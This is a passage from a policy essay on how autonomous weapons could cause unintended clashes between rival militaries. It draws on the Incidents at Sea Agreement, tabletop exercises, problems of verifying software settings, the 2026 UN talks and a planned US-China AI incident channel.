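The record of Aegis in combat is less reassuring. The Vincennes was an Aegis cruiser, as was the USS Gettysburg, which shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024 after days of operations against Houthi forces in Yemen. Both aviators ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation found several failures, including too little training with the rest of the carrier group. Aegis ships have spent decades at sea and far more often held fire correctly, so these two cases don't refute Scharre.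 But they show that good procedures can fail under attack, even when the aircraft belongs to the ship's own navy.

High reliability depends on many repetitions with prompt feedback, which an organisation can't get against an opponent's system it has never met. An aircraft carrier's crew may land dozens of aircraft in a day and discuss every poor landing, whereas two rival autonomous fleets might come close to each other only a few dozen times a year. Encounters without an accident are also weak evidence of safety. After *N* of them, one can be about 95 per cent confident only that the accident rate is below 3/*N* per encounter. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take 300 encounters, or six years at 50 a year. If the rival updates its software after five years, the earlier encounters may no longer show how its system will behave.

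Even if a navy doesn't know what a rival's drone will do, its crews can rehearse switching off their own drones, checking a strange track with another ship, or holding fire after a single hit. Exercises can also pit them against several invented opponents with different rules, so that they get used to being surprised.

The organisation also needs staff and records to learn from its mistakes. Defense News reports that a Pentagon inspector general's review in May 2026 found the department had lost or reassigned staff who worked on civilian harm and stopped funding a database on it. A senior committee on the subject had also stopped meeting. The review concerned civilian deaths rather than clashes between states, but the same gaps would make it harder to learn from any wrong attack.

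### Incidents at sea as a model

Rival navies have dealt with a similar problem. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, cut across each other's paths and staged mock attacks. In May 1967, the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972.

The agreement required commanders to stay clear of the other side's formations and use agreed signals. They could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and pilots could not perform aerobatics over them. Each side promised a few days' notice of dangerous exercises, and naval officers met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit how many ships either side could build or where on the high seas they could sail. It is a confidence-building measure,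 which is a rule, notice or channel intended to keep states from misreading each other's military activity.

Dangerous encounters became less common, though the easing of tension in the early 1970s probably helped too. The agreement did not prevent deliberate confrontation. In February 1988, two Soviet warships bumped American ones in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about the right to sail through Soviet territorial waters.

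Horowitz and Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement on this model in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The agreement would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near other forces, and reduce doubt about whether a person intended what a machine did. The paper also discusses marking autonomous systems and declaring areas where they may not go.

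Translating the 1972 rules into software would be hard because they set no minimum distance and relied on officers' judgement about what would endanger or hinder another ship. A program needs something it can measure. If the limit were 500 metres, an opponent could stay 501 metres away, or cross the line on purpose to make the other side's drone turn away. Leys's warning about predictable weapons applies here, but the harm is small as long as the rule makes the drone retreat instead of shoot.

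### Rules worth following alone

Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at CNAS, examined such rules in a tabletop exercise with Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes the exercise, based on a report that was about to be published in early 2024. Shugart had found that existing rules often don't fit uncrewed vessels. Some require a lookout at all times, which an uncrewed vessel can't have, and others cover only crewed ships and aircraft.

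The exercise was set in the South China Sea six years in the future. In the scenario, the United States sent a carrier group to support the Philippines against China, and both powers deployed many uncrewed submarines, ships and aircraft. The experts considered measures ranging from an American statement of new norms to extensive negotiations with China. They concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules even if China refused to accept them, or accepted and then broke them.

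Shugart gives three reasons. The United States would give up little, because it would probably program its vehicles that way anyway. A public statement would put pressure on China to moderate its behaviour. And there will be fewer accidents if only one side behaves unpredictably than if both do, much as a careful driver is safer than a reckless one even when other drivers are reckless.

The last reason is strong and fits the model of an automatic exchange, which either side can stop on its own. The first reason also limits what the rules achieve, because if American vehicles would behave safely anyway, the rules help mainly by telling others what to expect. The conclusion is also the judgement of experts in one exercise, and nobody ran the crisis repeatedly with and without the rules to compare the number of clashes.

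The main appeal of unilateral limits is that they require no trust. They work for keeping a distance or not firing back automatically, where restraint serves a navy's own interest. They are less useful where restraint would give the other side an advantage, as in the version of the delegation game where the faster side wins.

### Why nobody can inspect a software setting

An observer can count missiles on a launcher, but a drone that waits for approval may differ from one that doesn't by a single line in a settings file. Even if A's inspectors checked all of B's drones and found them set to wait, B could change the setting that evening. B would also be reluctant to show its code to a rival that could exploit it.

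Outside observers can sometimes tell that no person approved a shot, but they can't confirm that someone did. If a drone fires a fifth of a second after a target appears, no person can have approved that particular shot. If it fires after 30 seconds, a person may have approved it, or the software may have delayed firing. Radio signals have the same limitation as evidence. A drone without antennas, such as the one in Zaporizhzhia, can't receive an operator's approval by radio, but one that transmits may be sending only its position.

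Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in 2013 that states keep sealed records of each attack to show that a person had controlled it. A state could store the video and the operator's commands, and publish a hash, which is a short code calculated from the file. Changing the file would produce a different hash, so in a later dispute inspectors could confirm that nobody had altered the record since the state published the hash. They could not confirm that the record was genuine in the first place, and a state that had broken the rules might claim the file was lost. The method would still help a government that wanted to prove its innocence.

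Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. States that define the term differently could accuse each other of cheating while each believes it is complying.

The 1972 agreement avoided most of these problems because its rules covered behaviour that captains could see, such as whether another ship's guns were pointing at their own. Rules for autonomous weapons will likewise be easier to check if they cover things an opponent can observe, such as how close the drones come, how many there are, and whether they carry weapons.

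### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Decisions under the convention need the consent of all 128 member states. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted a final report by consensus, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The experts' report sets out elements for a possible agreement but does not settle whether it would be legally binding.

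The convention's Seventh Review Conference ran from 16 November until before dawn on Saturday 21 November. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) cites *The Guardian* as reporting that Russia actively obstructed stricter limits.

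The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026.

A large majority of states in the General Assembly support a treaty. In October, the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), 163 states supported it. Such resolutions go on to the full Assembly, but they don't oblige any state to give up a weapon.

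InfoCom reports that some observers and former officers think states should prepare to negotiate outside the UN framework. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage other countries from buying them, but it would not bind the countries whose fleets are most likely to start a major war by mistake.

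### The case for and against a binding treaty

Campaigners for a treaty mainly want to protect civilians, though some of their arguments also apply to unintended fights. The ICRC wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with limits on the rest. The ICRC has warned that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and contain, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, calls for action before the weapons become entrenched in military practice.

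They consider national policy a weak substitute. Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to security and other risks, and noted that it is valid only for a limited time. The American order to rewrite it in 2026 supports this criticism. A rival that wants to rely on American restraint has to consider that the next president or yearly review could end it.

The United States and Russia have argued in Geneva that existing law already governs these weapons. American officials also fear falling behind. In his memorandum, Trump accuses competitors of using military AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight", and the targeting doctrine cites their progress as a reason full autonomy may become necessary. If American officials are right about their competitors, a treaty that nobody can verify would restrain only the governments that keep their promises. Opponents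 of a treaty can also argue that automatic defences make a ship safer, which gives its captain less reason to strike first.

The strength of this objection depends on what the treaty would prohibit. A ban on weapons that target people would do little to prevent the clashes described here, in which drones attack ships, radars and aircraft. Limits on how long and how far a weapon may search, or on armed patrols near another state's forces, would address these clashes much more directly. Rivals could partly observe whether others were complying. Many existing automatic defences could remain, since they fire at incoming missiles close to the ship or base they protect. Such a narrow agreement has a better chance of reducing unintended fights than a general ban that the main rivals refuse to sign.

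### A line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed at their September 2026 summit to continue talks on advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

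The AI incident channel planned by the US and China may not cover weapons. The experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expect it to deal with software agents that break into computer networks, or with an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said both countries would first have to make companies report serious incidents at home and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

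A parallel military effort is more relevant to the problem. US and Chinese defence officials held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The two governments are also preparing a memorandum on crisis communication. Neither has announced specific rules for autonomous weapons.

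A channel would help most if a government used it before its malfunctioning drone had hurt anyone. In the earlier example, A's claim of a malfunction after the patrol boat sank lowered B's estimate that A had ordered the attack only from 30 to 22 per cent. A warning beforehand would be more convincing, because a government planning an attack would not want to put its target on guard. If A would send a warning before half of all accidents but only 5 per cent of planned attacks, receiving one would lower B's estimate to about 4 per cent. A's officers would have to discover the fault in time and be willing to admit it, and the message would have to reach B's patrol boats within minutes.

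The United States and China have a poor record of using their hotlines when relations are bad. China suspended a hotline in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it, but UA.News reports that they have rarely used it since.
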